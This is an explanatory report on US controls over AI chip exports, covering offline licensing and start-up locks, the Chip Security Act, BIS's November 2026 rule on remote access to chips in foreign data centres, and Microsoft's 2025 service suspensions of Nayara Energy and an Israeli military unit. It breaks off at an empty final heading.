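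Two papers from 2025 leave this question open. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, Aidan O'Gara, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues drew on a workshop with specialists from several fields and called for more research before anyone relied on such mechanisms. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed a separate processor to monitor the accelerator, with both inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Manufacturers would have to design, test and mass-produce that enclosure.

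By 2026, Fleet Intelligence had brought one part of offline licensing into everyday use, the signature that newer Nvidia chips use to prove their identity. The missing part is a function that slows or stops the chip when its permit expires.

### The Chip Security Act and Foster's start-up lock

In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters that he was planning a bill on exported AI chips. It would require US regulators to write rules for tracking the chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster acknowledged that blocking start-up would be technically harder than tracking.

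Later that month, he became the Democratic co-lead on the Chip Security Act, sponsored by Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). The May 2025 House text gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). It listed ways of changing how illegally acquired chips function as one subject for further study, but didn't require a start-up lock.

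The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act* page. The bill's main provisions would require the Commerce Department to put location verification in place and study further safeguards, and require chip makers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that carrying out the bill would cost about $12 million through 2031. That is very little for a system meant to cover goods worth billions, and it does not include what chip makers would spend on their products.

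By December 2026, the requirement had become somewhat looser. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes a duty to equip exported AI chips with "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion. Fleet Intelligence is already a form of inventory monitoring, so the word "or" might let Nvidia meet the requirement with software that its customers can switch off. That would depend largely on how Commerce wrote the detailed rules.

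If a buyer in Malaysia smuggled a 72-chip system to Shanghai, the Chip Security Act would make Nvidia more likely to notice and would require it to report what it knew, but the system would keep running. Foster's start-up lock, if it worked, would make the system useless at the next restart unless its new owner could get a valid permit.

The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval leaders needed to attach the bills to the annual defence package, people familiar with the talks told Eastland. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century but has not yet passed this one. If the final text keeps the 180-day deadline and becomes law before the end of the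 year, Commerce would have until about June 2027 to impose the requirement.

The start-up lock is still a proposal. None of the published summaries of the Chip Security Act includes it, and the closest Congress has come is the bill's requirement for further study of safeguards.

### The dispute over kill switches

A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a machine, and a backdoor is a hidden way into a system. In August 2025, Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), the company argued that hackers could exploit a kill switch and that it would introduce other weaknesses. A hospital or power company that relied on the chips would then have to worry about whoever could operate the switch and anyone who might steal access to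 it.

Nvidia pointed to the Clipper chip, an encryption device designed to let the authorities decode messages, which the US government promoted in 1993. In 1994, the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could get around the government's access while still using the encryption. The chip therefore left lawful users with a weakness that determined users could avoid, and the government soon gave up on it.

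Offline licensing meets part of this objection. The chip doesn't have to accept shutdown commands from the internet, so hackers have no such channel to take over. If thieves stole the issuer's signing key, they could produce permits for smuggled chips, which would defeat the control but wouldn't shut down anyone's data centre. But lawful owners would have to renew their permits, so an attacker who kept the issuer offline for longer than the permits lasted could stop every chip that depended on it. The issuer's government could also stop those chips by blocking renewals. Longer permits and several independent issuers would reduce the risk from an attack, though longer permits would also give smugglers more time.

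Nvidia used to object to tracking as well. Eastland reports that it belonged to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes an earlier company statement: "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." Fleet Intelligence doesn't contradict that statement, because customers install the agent themselves and can inspect its published code. This openness gives an honest data centre good reason to trust the software, but a smuggler will use the same freedom to remove it.

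### Foreign buyers

Buyers outside the United States may not want hardware that a US agency can restrict. An early sign of this came from China in the summer of 2025, just after the US government agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions and claims by American experts that the technology for locating Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, according to press reports.

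Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy chips made in China, so the security concern may have been partly a pretext. Even so, the episode shows that US proposals can reduce Nvidia's sales before anyone has built the functions they call for. A chip that could actually be disabled remotely would give foreign governments stronger grounds for the same complaint.

The location requirement matters most for buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, where Nvidia wants to sell its best chips and the US government worries that they will be diverted. Supporters of the Chip Security Act say that reliable tracking would make those sales easier to approve. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that some industry groups feared the bill would hurt American sales abroad, and that companies backing it rejected this in a letter in June 2026. Businesses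 that sell tracking technology would profit from such a law, so their assurances deserve some caution. But a Malaysian data centre might well accept a location check if the alternative was no chips, as it was for some buyers when Nvidia suspended deliveries to the region in November.

A lock is riskier for the buyer than a location check, because a government could later refuse permits over a dispute unrelated to smuggling. The buyer would own the chip but depend on a foreign authority to keep it running, as a cloud customer depends on a provider. Some buyers would probably accept a lock in exchange for a lower price, while others would look for a supplier in another country.

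### Chips already sold

New requirements would apply mainly to new chips, but millions of AI chips without a lock are already in use. Some of them could be locked later. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a form of offline licensing that a manufacturer could add through a firmware update. The chip would need certain security features, including protection against reinstalling older firmware, and public documents suggested that the H100 had them. Petrie acknowledged that the design would still be vulnerable to physical attacks, but he expected these to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

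A firmware update can protect a chip only if someone installs it. A lawful provider might install it to keep its warranty or its place in Nvidia's partner programme, but the operator of a smuggled server has a strong incentive to keep the old firmware. Nvidia could make its future software run only on chips with the new firmware. This would gradually make chips with the old firmware less convenient for new kinds of work, though not for the models they already run.

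## The November 2026 US rule on chips already installed abroad

Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips have been renting them in Southeast Asian data centres. Their engineers log in from China, run training jobs and download the results.

This kind of renting grew as the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips, well out of proportion to their economies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links the rise to data centres that sold computing power to customers in China, though smugglers probably took some of the chips. In October 2023, BIS issued a rule requiring a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. But the rule did not expressly cover a chip that stayed in Malaysia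 while a Chinese company rented it.

BIS addressed these rentals in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule already binds companies, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

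### Which rentals need a licence

The main provision is the new section 744.24 of the US export regulations. It requires a BIS licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre is giving, or is about to give, certain customers access to more than a set amount of computing power. These customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

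The requirement applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, including those that American companies run. BIS allows no licence exceptions and decides each application case by case. The National Law Review concludes that section 744.24 does not cover chips in a data centre in Virginia, because they have not been exported. A Chinese company that loses its account in Johor might therefore look for one in the United States.

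Renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the requirement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS also counts computing power that a data centre rents to an intermediary that uses it to train models for a D:5 company, or that supplies models to one. If a Singapore start-up rents 1,000 H100s to build a model for a firm in Shenzhen, the data centre's supplier must treat that computing power as going to the Shenzhen firm. The supplier would have trouble discovering this from the start-up's name and ownership, because it would need to know who the start-up's customers are.

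BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content on shopping sites and social media. The arrangement must be reported to BIS, and the customer may use the chips for nothing else. A social-media company could use the exception for chips that choose which videos to show its users, but not if it also trained a chatbot on them.

### The 12-million threshold

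BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP). The calculation starts with the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each of these is a multiplication followed by an addition, so it counts as two operations. The result is then multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

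Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, with multiplications and additions counted separately. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. It performs half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same.

To get the aggregate TPP of a group of chips, BIS adds up the figures for the individual chips. The licence requirement starts above 12,000,000, and

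12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

That is 95 of the common eight-chip servers. With newer chips, a data centre reaches the threshold with far less equipment, as estimates in the National Law Review show:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
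| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era chip export framework that the Trump administration never enforced, would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

A customer below the threshold can still do a lot of computing by running its chips for longer, because TPP measures computing power at one time and not how long it is used. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. A company with 757 H100s gets about 18,000 chip-hours a day, so it could match that run in about five months without its data centre needing a licence under section 744.24. Developers of the most advanced models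 now use far larger clusters, so the threshold would restrict them much more.

BIS referred to access for "companies", in the plural, which suggests that a data centre has to add up what all its D:5 customers use. Three Chinese start-ups using 300 H100s each would then take it over the threshold. An operator can't avoid this by dividing the chips among its sites, because the rule also counts "linked data centers", which are separate sites, connected digitally or otherwise, that share resources and workloads as a single whole.

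Splitting the work among unrelated operators is harder to prevent. If a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of five companies with unconnected systems, it has 3,500 chips, but each company is below the threshold. The developer could try to connect the clusters itself, which might make them "linked", but the companies might not know about one another.

### What suppliers have to find out

A supplier has "knowledge" of a restricted use if it is aware of a high probability of one, as under General Prohibition Ten. Section 744.24 adds that, to show it did not know, a supplier must obtain information about how the foreign data centre checks its own customers and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether D:5 companies or people directly or indirectly own or control any customer. BIS wanted to prevent Chinese companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings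 or spinoffs".

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker has an order for 200 eight-chip servers from a data centre in Johor. The server maker asks about the centre's customers, and the centre refuses to answer because its contracts are confidential. The refusal is a warning sign. Unless the server maker resolves it before shipping, BIS will presume that the company knew of a restricted use, and the company will need a licence. Even if the data centre has no Chinese customers, it has to reveal something about its customers to get the servers.

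This gives honest operators a good reason to check their customers. The checks are weaker against an operator that lies, as executives at the Southeast Asian firm in the Supermicro case allegedly did about where their servers were going. A dishonest operator could give the server maker a customer list that leaves out the Chinese company using half its machines, and the server maker has no access to the operator's billing records.

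According to Jones Day, a supplier that ships without a licence must also notify the recipient that a licence will be required if the chips are later used to provide D:5 companies with more than 12 million TPP, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for this purpose must obtain it. The notice makes it hard for the recipient to claim later that it didn't know about the requirement. But a supplier couldn't have sent such a notice with chips it delivered in 2024, and some of those chips have changed hands since.

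### When the use of an installed chip changes

Most export rules apply when an item moves, but Section 744.24 can also apply when a chip stays in place and only the customer changes. The US export regulations already treated a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a "transfer (in-country)". In the November rule, BIS applies this to rented computing power, so an operator that starts providing restricted access is making a transfer and needs permission.

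For example, a Malaysian operator might have bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and rented them to local banks. If it signs a contract in January 2027 to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, it needs a BIS licence first, even though the chips have been in Malaysia for more than two years. The duty applies to whoever has the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this is true whether or not that company took part in the original sale, so an operator that bought the chips second-hand also needs a licence.

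A change may also happen without the operator doing anything. If a Chinese group buys a Singapore company that rents 900 H100s from a data centre, the data centre probably needs a licence to keep serving the company, because it now has a Chinese parent. Operators will therefore have to keep checking who owns their customers after the contract is signed.

### Ninety days for existing customers

Many data centres were already renting to Chinese companies when the rule came out. Those that provide "significant" computing power to D:5 companies and want to continue have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks it probably means more than 12 million TPP.

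Accounts of what happens after that date differ. Jones Day and WilmerHale describe the licence as a condition of continuing the service, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that operators without one will face restrictions on future exports. Both descriptions come from section 744.24(b)(3), quoted by Morrison Foerster, under which operators must obtain the licence to continue those services or "face future export restrictions". The paragraph names no other consequence and does not order anyone to switch off a chip.

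It is less clear whether BIS could also fine an operator merely for continuing an existing rental. An operator that has rented the same chips to the same Chinese company since 2025 hasn't changed their use, so it hasn't obviously made a transfer. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. An operator that takes on a new Chinese customer above the threshold after 19 November has changed the use of its chips, and can face ordinary export-control penalties if it does so without a licence.

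The deadline is tight for operators that want to comply. The rule requires them to hold a licence by then, not just to have applied for one, and BIS can take 90 days or longer to decide. An operator that applied on 1 December might wait until 1 March, two weeks after the deadline. Some operators will probably have to choose between suspending a customer in February and hoping that BIS tolerates a pending application.

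Ninety days is a long warning for the customer. A Chinese company with 1,500 H100s gets about 3.2 million chip-hours in that time, more than DeepSeek reported using for V3's final training run. It can finish training a model, download the weights and run the model elsewhere. A licence refusal in February would then affect its next model.

### Who closes the account

The rule withdraws permission for the rental but gives BIS no technical means of stopping it. BIS can't log in to a data centre in Johor or disable the chips remotely, so the Chinese customer stays online unless the operator agrees to comply. An operator that agrees can end the rental within minutes. It could also cut the customer from 1,500 H100s to 700 and leave its other customers alone, provided that no other D:5 company was using its machines.

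If an operator refuses, BIS can fine it and put it on the Entity List, and wilful violations of the export-control statute can carry prison sentences. These threats are serious for a company with American offices, customers or bank accounts, but a local operator with none of these may worry more about getting its next order of chips.

BIS can now refuse that order more easily. Another part of the November rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to move them between companies within one of those countries, whatever their use. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, where transactions involving only certain preapproved companies are exempt. A Malaysian operator that keeps an unlicensed Chinese customer will therefore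 probably need BIS's permission for its next servers, and BIS can refuse without proving a violation in court.

How well this works depends on how much the operator expects to need new chips. A growing cloud company needs each new generation of Nvidia chips to compete, so losing access to them could cost it more than losing one Chinese customer. An operator with a single building, paid-off chips and a Chinese tenant willing to pay a premium has less to lose. It could keep the tenant for several years while its chips aged.

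If an operator changed the use of its chips without a required licence, General Prohibition Ten would apply to the chips as it does to smuggled servers. They would become harder to repair and finance, but they could keep running.

BIS first has to find out about the rental. The suppliers' questions and foreign governments may help. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Such figures can show that a site is bigger than its owner admits, but not who its customers are. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations, which may give governments in the region their own reasons to put pressure on operators.

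### Two earlier approaches in 2026

BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 was more lenient about installed chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the government's retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had left it unclear whether the 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS confirmed that it did, but did not require bona fide data centres, those that had acquired their chips for genuine business of their own, to stop using chips they had already installed. Under the November rule, such an operator could need a licence to keep its existing Chinese customers.

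The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China also deals with remote access, but before the chips leave the seller. A sale qualifies for case-by-case review only if the recipient screens its remote users. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Federal Register text gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

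A Chinese buyer that dislikes the January condition can decline the chips, but a Malaysian operator that bought H100s in 2024 had already paid for them when BIS introduced the restriction in section 744.24. BIS can enforce the January condition by refusing the next licence, but in both cases it relies on whoever runs the machines to keep barred users out.

The two rules fit together awkwardly. A Chinese company can apply for a licence to import 1,000 H200s into China, where US officials have little chance of inspecting them. If it rents the same number in Malaysia, the data centre also needs a licence, even though the United States has much more influence there and the operator could close the account at any time. Beijing has been withholding import approval for Nvidia chips, so renting abroad may be easier for many Chinese developers despite the new restriction.

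### Does BIS have the authority?

Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes from BIS's 2009 and 2014 advice on cloud computing that, before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving restricted countries remote access.

BIS now says that some of these rentals have been unlawful since 2023. It bases this on the words "for an entity" in section 744.23(a)(3), the older provision on chips for companies from China and other D:5 countries. In the introduction to the November rule, BIS wrote that this provision "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where the Chinese company receives the chips. On this reading, the provision also applies if a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, with more than 50 percent of its computing power.

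This test can give a different result from the 12-million threshold. A data centre that has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a Chinese company provides it with about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold in section 744.24. But the company uses 60 percent of the centre, so exporting the chips there for that purpose would have required a licence under the older provision as BIS reads it. If the centre had 10,000 H100s and rented 2,000 to the company, the rental would exceed the threshold, but the older provision, on the same reading, would not have required a licence because the company would use only 20 percent of the centre.

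BIS's reading can be reconciled with its earlier advice. The 2009 and 2014 opinions dealt with the service that a provider gives its user, while section 744.23 deals with shipping the chip. Even if renting out a chip is not an export, an American company could still be exporting the chip "for" a Chinese customer when it sends the chip to Malaysia for that customer to rent. That reading is plausible when a Chinese company arranges for a data centre and takes nearly all its capacity from the start. It is harder to defend as a general rule with a 50 percent limit, because the wording that Holland & Knight quote from the older provision contains no percentage, and operators had no obvious way to know what the limit was.

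BIS has told companies to report themselves if they violated the older requirement. For an operator that followed the earlier advice, reporting might reduce the penalty and would let it ask for permission to keep using the chips. But the operator would also be conceding that the original export was illegal, and its bank and suppliers could then no longer claim ignorance under General Prohibition Ten. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", and operators have good reason to get legal advice before accepting them.

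It is also unclear whether Congress has given BIS the power to regulate remote access. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers of items. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would extend that law to remote access through cloud services, including access to AI chips. BIS supported the bill, but Congress has not passed it. According to WilmerHale, BIS apparently thought it needed the new law.

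BIS can answer that it is regulating chips and their uses, as it has long done, and that it supported the bill only to remove any doubt about its authority. This argument is strongest for new shipments, because a government that can forbid an export can also forbid it for a particular use. It is also fairly strong when an operator changes how it uses its chips, because the regulations already treated such a change as a transfer. It is weakest for the demand that existing operators get a licence to continue an unchanged service. That may be why BIS threatened those operators with restrictions on future exports, which it clearly has the power to impose.

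An operator might have trouble getting a court to decide this question. The 2018 act exempts BIS's export-control decisions from most of the usual judicial review of government agencies, so a challenger would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution. Few operators that hope to buy more Nvidia chips will want to sue BIS, because it licenses the exports.

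BIS also described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If they did, BIS may not enforce it with much enthusiasm.

### Effects on data centres and their customers

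The law firms expect the rule to create a lot of work for companies with no Chinese customers. Katten note that it affects those who finance data centres as well as those who own or supply them. A lender to a Malaysian data centre may now want to see the centre's customer checks, because the borrower could lose access to future chips if it has a large unlicensed Chinese tenant. Holland & Knight point out that BIS seems to want operators to check who controls a customer as well as who owns it. Company records usually show ownership but may not show control through a contract, a loan or a family connection.

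Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computers that serve D:5 customers from the rest. This would make the total easier to calculate and might keep sites from counting as linked. However, cloud companies save money by moving work to whichever machines are free, which would be harder if some were reserved for Chinese customers.

Nvidia has reportedly capped Chinese business at 49 percent for companies that rent out its chips. This cap is consistent with BIS's reading of the 2023 provision, since a data centre that stays below it has no Chinese customer with more than half of its computing power. But it would not keep a large data centre within the new threshold. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies under the cap. Those chips total nearly 78 million TPP, more than six times the amount that requires a licence.

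Chinese developers that lose large rentals will probably try several substitutes, such as renting smaller clusters from more companies, using data centres in the United States, buying smuggled chips, or doing more of their work on Chinese chips. Each is likely to be slower, more expensive or riskier than renting 5,000 H100s in Johor, so the rule could do real damage to their plans even if many kept some access. The effect will depend heavily on how many licences BIS grants, and operators can predict little from its promise to review applications case by case.

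## Microsoft's cut-offs of Nayara Energy and an Israeli military unit

A data-centre operator that decides to obey the November 2026 rule still has to carry out the cut-off. Microsoft withdrew services from two customers in 2025, for other reasons. In July it suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner under EU sanctions, and restored them about eight days later. In September it disabled some of an Israeli military intelligence unit's services, seven weeks after journalists described how the unit used them.

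In both cases, Microsoft cut off general cloud services such as email, file storage and ready-made AI tools, not rented accelerators. A provider suspends a customer that rents accelerators in much the same way, but that customer would lose different things.

### How a provider suspends a customer

The provider can begin by blocking sign-in, which keeps the customer's employees out of their accounts. But programs often connect without anyone signing in, using stored keys or temporary credentials called tokens. A token may keep working for about an hour after the provider blocks the account, so the provider has to cancel keys and tokens too.

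A training job that is already running can continue after the provider blocks all of the customer's employees from logging in, and it can keep sending results to storage elsewhere. To end the customer's use, the provider has to shut the machines down or disconnect them from the network. Shutting down a machine clears its working memory and, on many accelerator servers, erases the fast local disks, so the customer loses whatever it has not saved to permanent storage.

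The provider can then keep the customer's stored data but block access to it, let the customer download it, or delete it. Only deletion is irreversible, so a provider that might be wrong about a customer has good reason to wait before deleting.

Contracts determine how much warning a customer gets. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, has long reserved the right in its standard agreement to suspend customers "immediately upon notice", for example if their use creates a security risk or could make Amazon liable. When a contract ends in the ordinary way, AWS keeps the data for 30 days so that the customer can retrieve it. AWS does not promise this if it ends the contract for cause, which includes ending it to comply with the law.

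Microsoft's standard online subscription agreement has been somewhat more lenient. It limits a suspension to the "minimum necessary portion" of the service and requires Microsoft to give notice unless it reasonably believes it must act at once. Customers whose subscriptions end normally have had 90 days to extract their data. But if a suspended customer does not resolve the problem within 60 days, Microsoft may end the subscription and delete the data without that grace period. A company on a sanctions list may be unable to resolve the problem, because only the government that listed it can take it off the list.

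### Nayara loses its email

Nayara runs India's third-biggest refinery, at Vadinar in Gujarat. The Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of it. On 18 July 2025, the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1476* (2025) added Nayara to the EU's asset-freeze list. The EU's stated reason was that Nayara, as a major refiner of Russian crude, was involved in a sector that provides substantial revenue to the Russian government.

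Microsoft stopped serving Nayara four days later, on 22 July, according to sources quoted in *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner Nayara takes Microsoft to court over outage* (Verma, 2025). Employees could no longer use their Outlook email or Teams, Microsoft's program for chat and video meetings. Nayara said Microsoft had given no notice and was blocking its access to its own data, even though Nayara had paid for its licences in full. Microsoft declined to comment.

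Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff.com so that its employees could email each other, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Rediff could supply new mailboxes quickly, but the old messages and files were still on Microsoft's systems. Nayara also reduced production at the refinery in July because it was short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, not because it had lost its email.

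Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an interim order requiring Microsoft to resume the service. Its lawyers relied on a section of Indian arbitration law that lets a court protect one side while a contract dispute is pending (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). They argued that Microsoft had broken the Microsoft Business and Services Agreement, its framework contract with Nayara.

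At the first hearing of *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025), on 28 July, the Delhi High Court notified Microsoft of the case and set a second hearing for 30 July, but did not order the company to do anything. Microsoft had restored the services by the second hearing. The court closed the case that day without deciding who was right, and left Nayara free to file again. On 6 August, the court allowed Nayara to send Microsoft any remaining grievances and said Microsoft would address them.

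WorldECR (2025) reports that Nayara said afterwards that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour. The orders do not support that, since the judge expressly left all the parties' arguments open. But the petition probably helped, because Microsoft restored the service within two days of the first hearing, and its Indian subsidiary would have had to obey an Indian court. Microsoft was also talking to the EU about "service continuity" for Nayara, so it may have had other reasons to restore the service.

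### Did EU sanctions require the suspension?

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 269/2014* (2014) forbids making "funds or economic resources" available to a listed company, directly or indirectly. The regulation defines economic resources as assets of every kind, tangible or intangible, that are not funds but "may be used to obtain funds, goods or services". The prohibition does not mention services as such.

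An email account fits this definition poorly, because Nayara could hardly sell its mailboxes or exchange them for goods such as crude oil. A transferable software licence fits better. The European Commission (2023) has taken a broad view of intangible assets, and told intellectual property offices to reject new applications from listed persons because a new right would count as an economic resource. But a trademark's owner can sell or license it, which a Teams user ordinarily can't do with an account. Rented accelerators are more like a trademark, because a customer may be able to make money by reselling the machine hours or using them to run a paid service.

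The regulation also has to apply to the company providing the service. Article 17, as the Council of the European Union adopted it, covers companies incorporated in the EU, EU nationals anywhere in the world, and any company "in respect of any business done in whole or in part within the Union". Microsoft is an American company, and the subsidiary that Nayara sued is Indian. If that subsidiary served Nayara from Indian data centres with Indian staff, the regulation arguably did not apply. But it may well have applied if some of Nayara's data was in Ireland, or if engineers there maintained the accounts.

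India's government condemned the listing as extraterritorial, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Rystad*. Manfredi, in a research paper for the College of Europe, prefers the term "territorial extension", because EU sanctions apply to foreign conduct only when it has some link to the EU. On that view, whether the sanctions applied to Microsoft's work depends largely on where Microsoft did it, which the company has not disclosed.

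Microsoft restored the service while Nayara was still on the list. It may have got permission from an EU country, since national authorities can authorize some exceptions to the freeze, including for a listed company's basic needs. Or it may have moved the work away from its European staff and servers, or its lawyers may have decided that email was not an economic resource after all. Unless Microsoft had a permit, it probably went further than the sanctions required, at least by cutting off everything at once.

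Lawyers call this overcompliance, which means refusing business that sanctions allow. Companies do it because wrongly serving a customer can hurt them far more than wrongly refusing one. Under a 2024 directive, EU countries must be able to fine companies at least 5 percent of their worldwide turnover, or at least €40 million, for serious sanctions offences. Microsoft's revenue was about $282 billion in the year to June 2025, so a 5 percent fine would be about $14 billion. Nayara's subscriptions can't have been worth more than a tiny fraction of that. If Microsoft wrongly suspended Nayara, it risked a lawsuit and some bad publicity.

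A provider could reduce the harm of such caution by suspending fewer services. For instance, Microsoft could have refused new purchases but left the mailboxes open while its lawyers studied the regulation. This would have been riskier, because anything Microsoft supplied in the meantime might have counted as a breach.

EU rules are clearer about services to companies in Russia. A separate regulation bars EU operators from providing listed services to the Russian government or to "entities established in Russia", and the European Commission (2026) confirmed that EU subsidiaries of Russian companies must also comply. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Sanctions Update*, the Commission added two services to those its guidance describes as prohibited in January 2026: hosted AI models and computing on graphics processors, whether provided through an API or a cloud platform. An EU cloud company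 therefore can't rent accelerators to a firm in Moscow. The ban doesn't cover Nayara, which is established in India, so a provider serving a similar company would still have to interpret the term "economic resources".

### The Israeli unit and its subscriptions

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian published an investigation with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025) summarizes their allegation that an Israeli intelligence unit relied on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store and analyse vast numbers of intercepted civilian communications. The Guardian identified the unit as Unit 8200, the military's signals-intelligence agency, and the people under surveillance as Palestinians. The unit's unofficial motto for the project was reportedly "a million calls an hour".

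Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, 2025). He did not name the unit, but the Guardian reported that it was Unit 8200, according to The National (2025).

No government had ordered Microsoft to act. Smith wrote that Microsoft, like every company, decides what products and services to offer its customers. The review found that the use violated Microsoft's terms of service, according to the Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek.

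CTech reports that Microsoft's investigators used corporate records, financial statements, contracts and internal correspondence. Microsoft did not look at the unit's data. These documents were enough to confirm parts of the Guardian's account, including that the defence ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services.

In May 2025, Microsoft had announced that an earlier review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft presumably already had many of the same billing records and contracts, but the journalists' sources told it which unit, country and kind of project to look for. Storage records can show that a customer keeps thousands of terabytes in the Netherlands, but not whether the files are phone calls or satellite images.

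Microsoft could cut off one unit because Azure divides a customer's services into subscriptions. A subscription is a group of machines, storage and other services that the customer manages and pays for together, and Microsoft can disable one subscription without affecting the others. This works well if each project has its own subscription. If the surveillance archive had shared a subscription with the unit's payroll, Microsoft would have had to shut down both or identify and disable the individual services.

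The Israeli military still had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. The Associated Press asked Microsoft how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance work to one of those, and Microsoft would not answer. An anonymous Israeli security official said the decision caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The official had a reason to play down the effect, but the unit also had plenty of time to prepare.

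### Fifty days of warning

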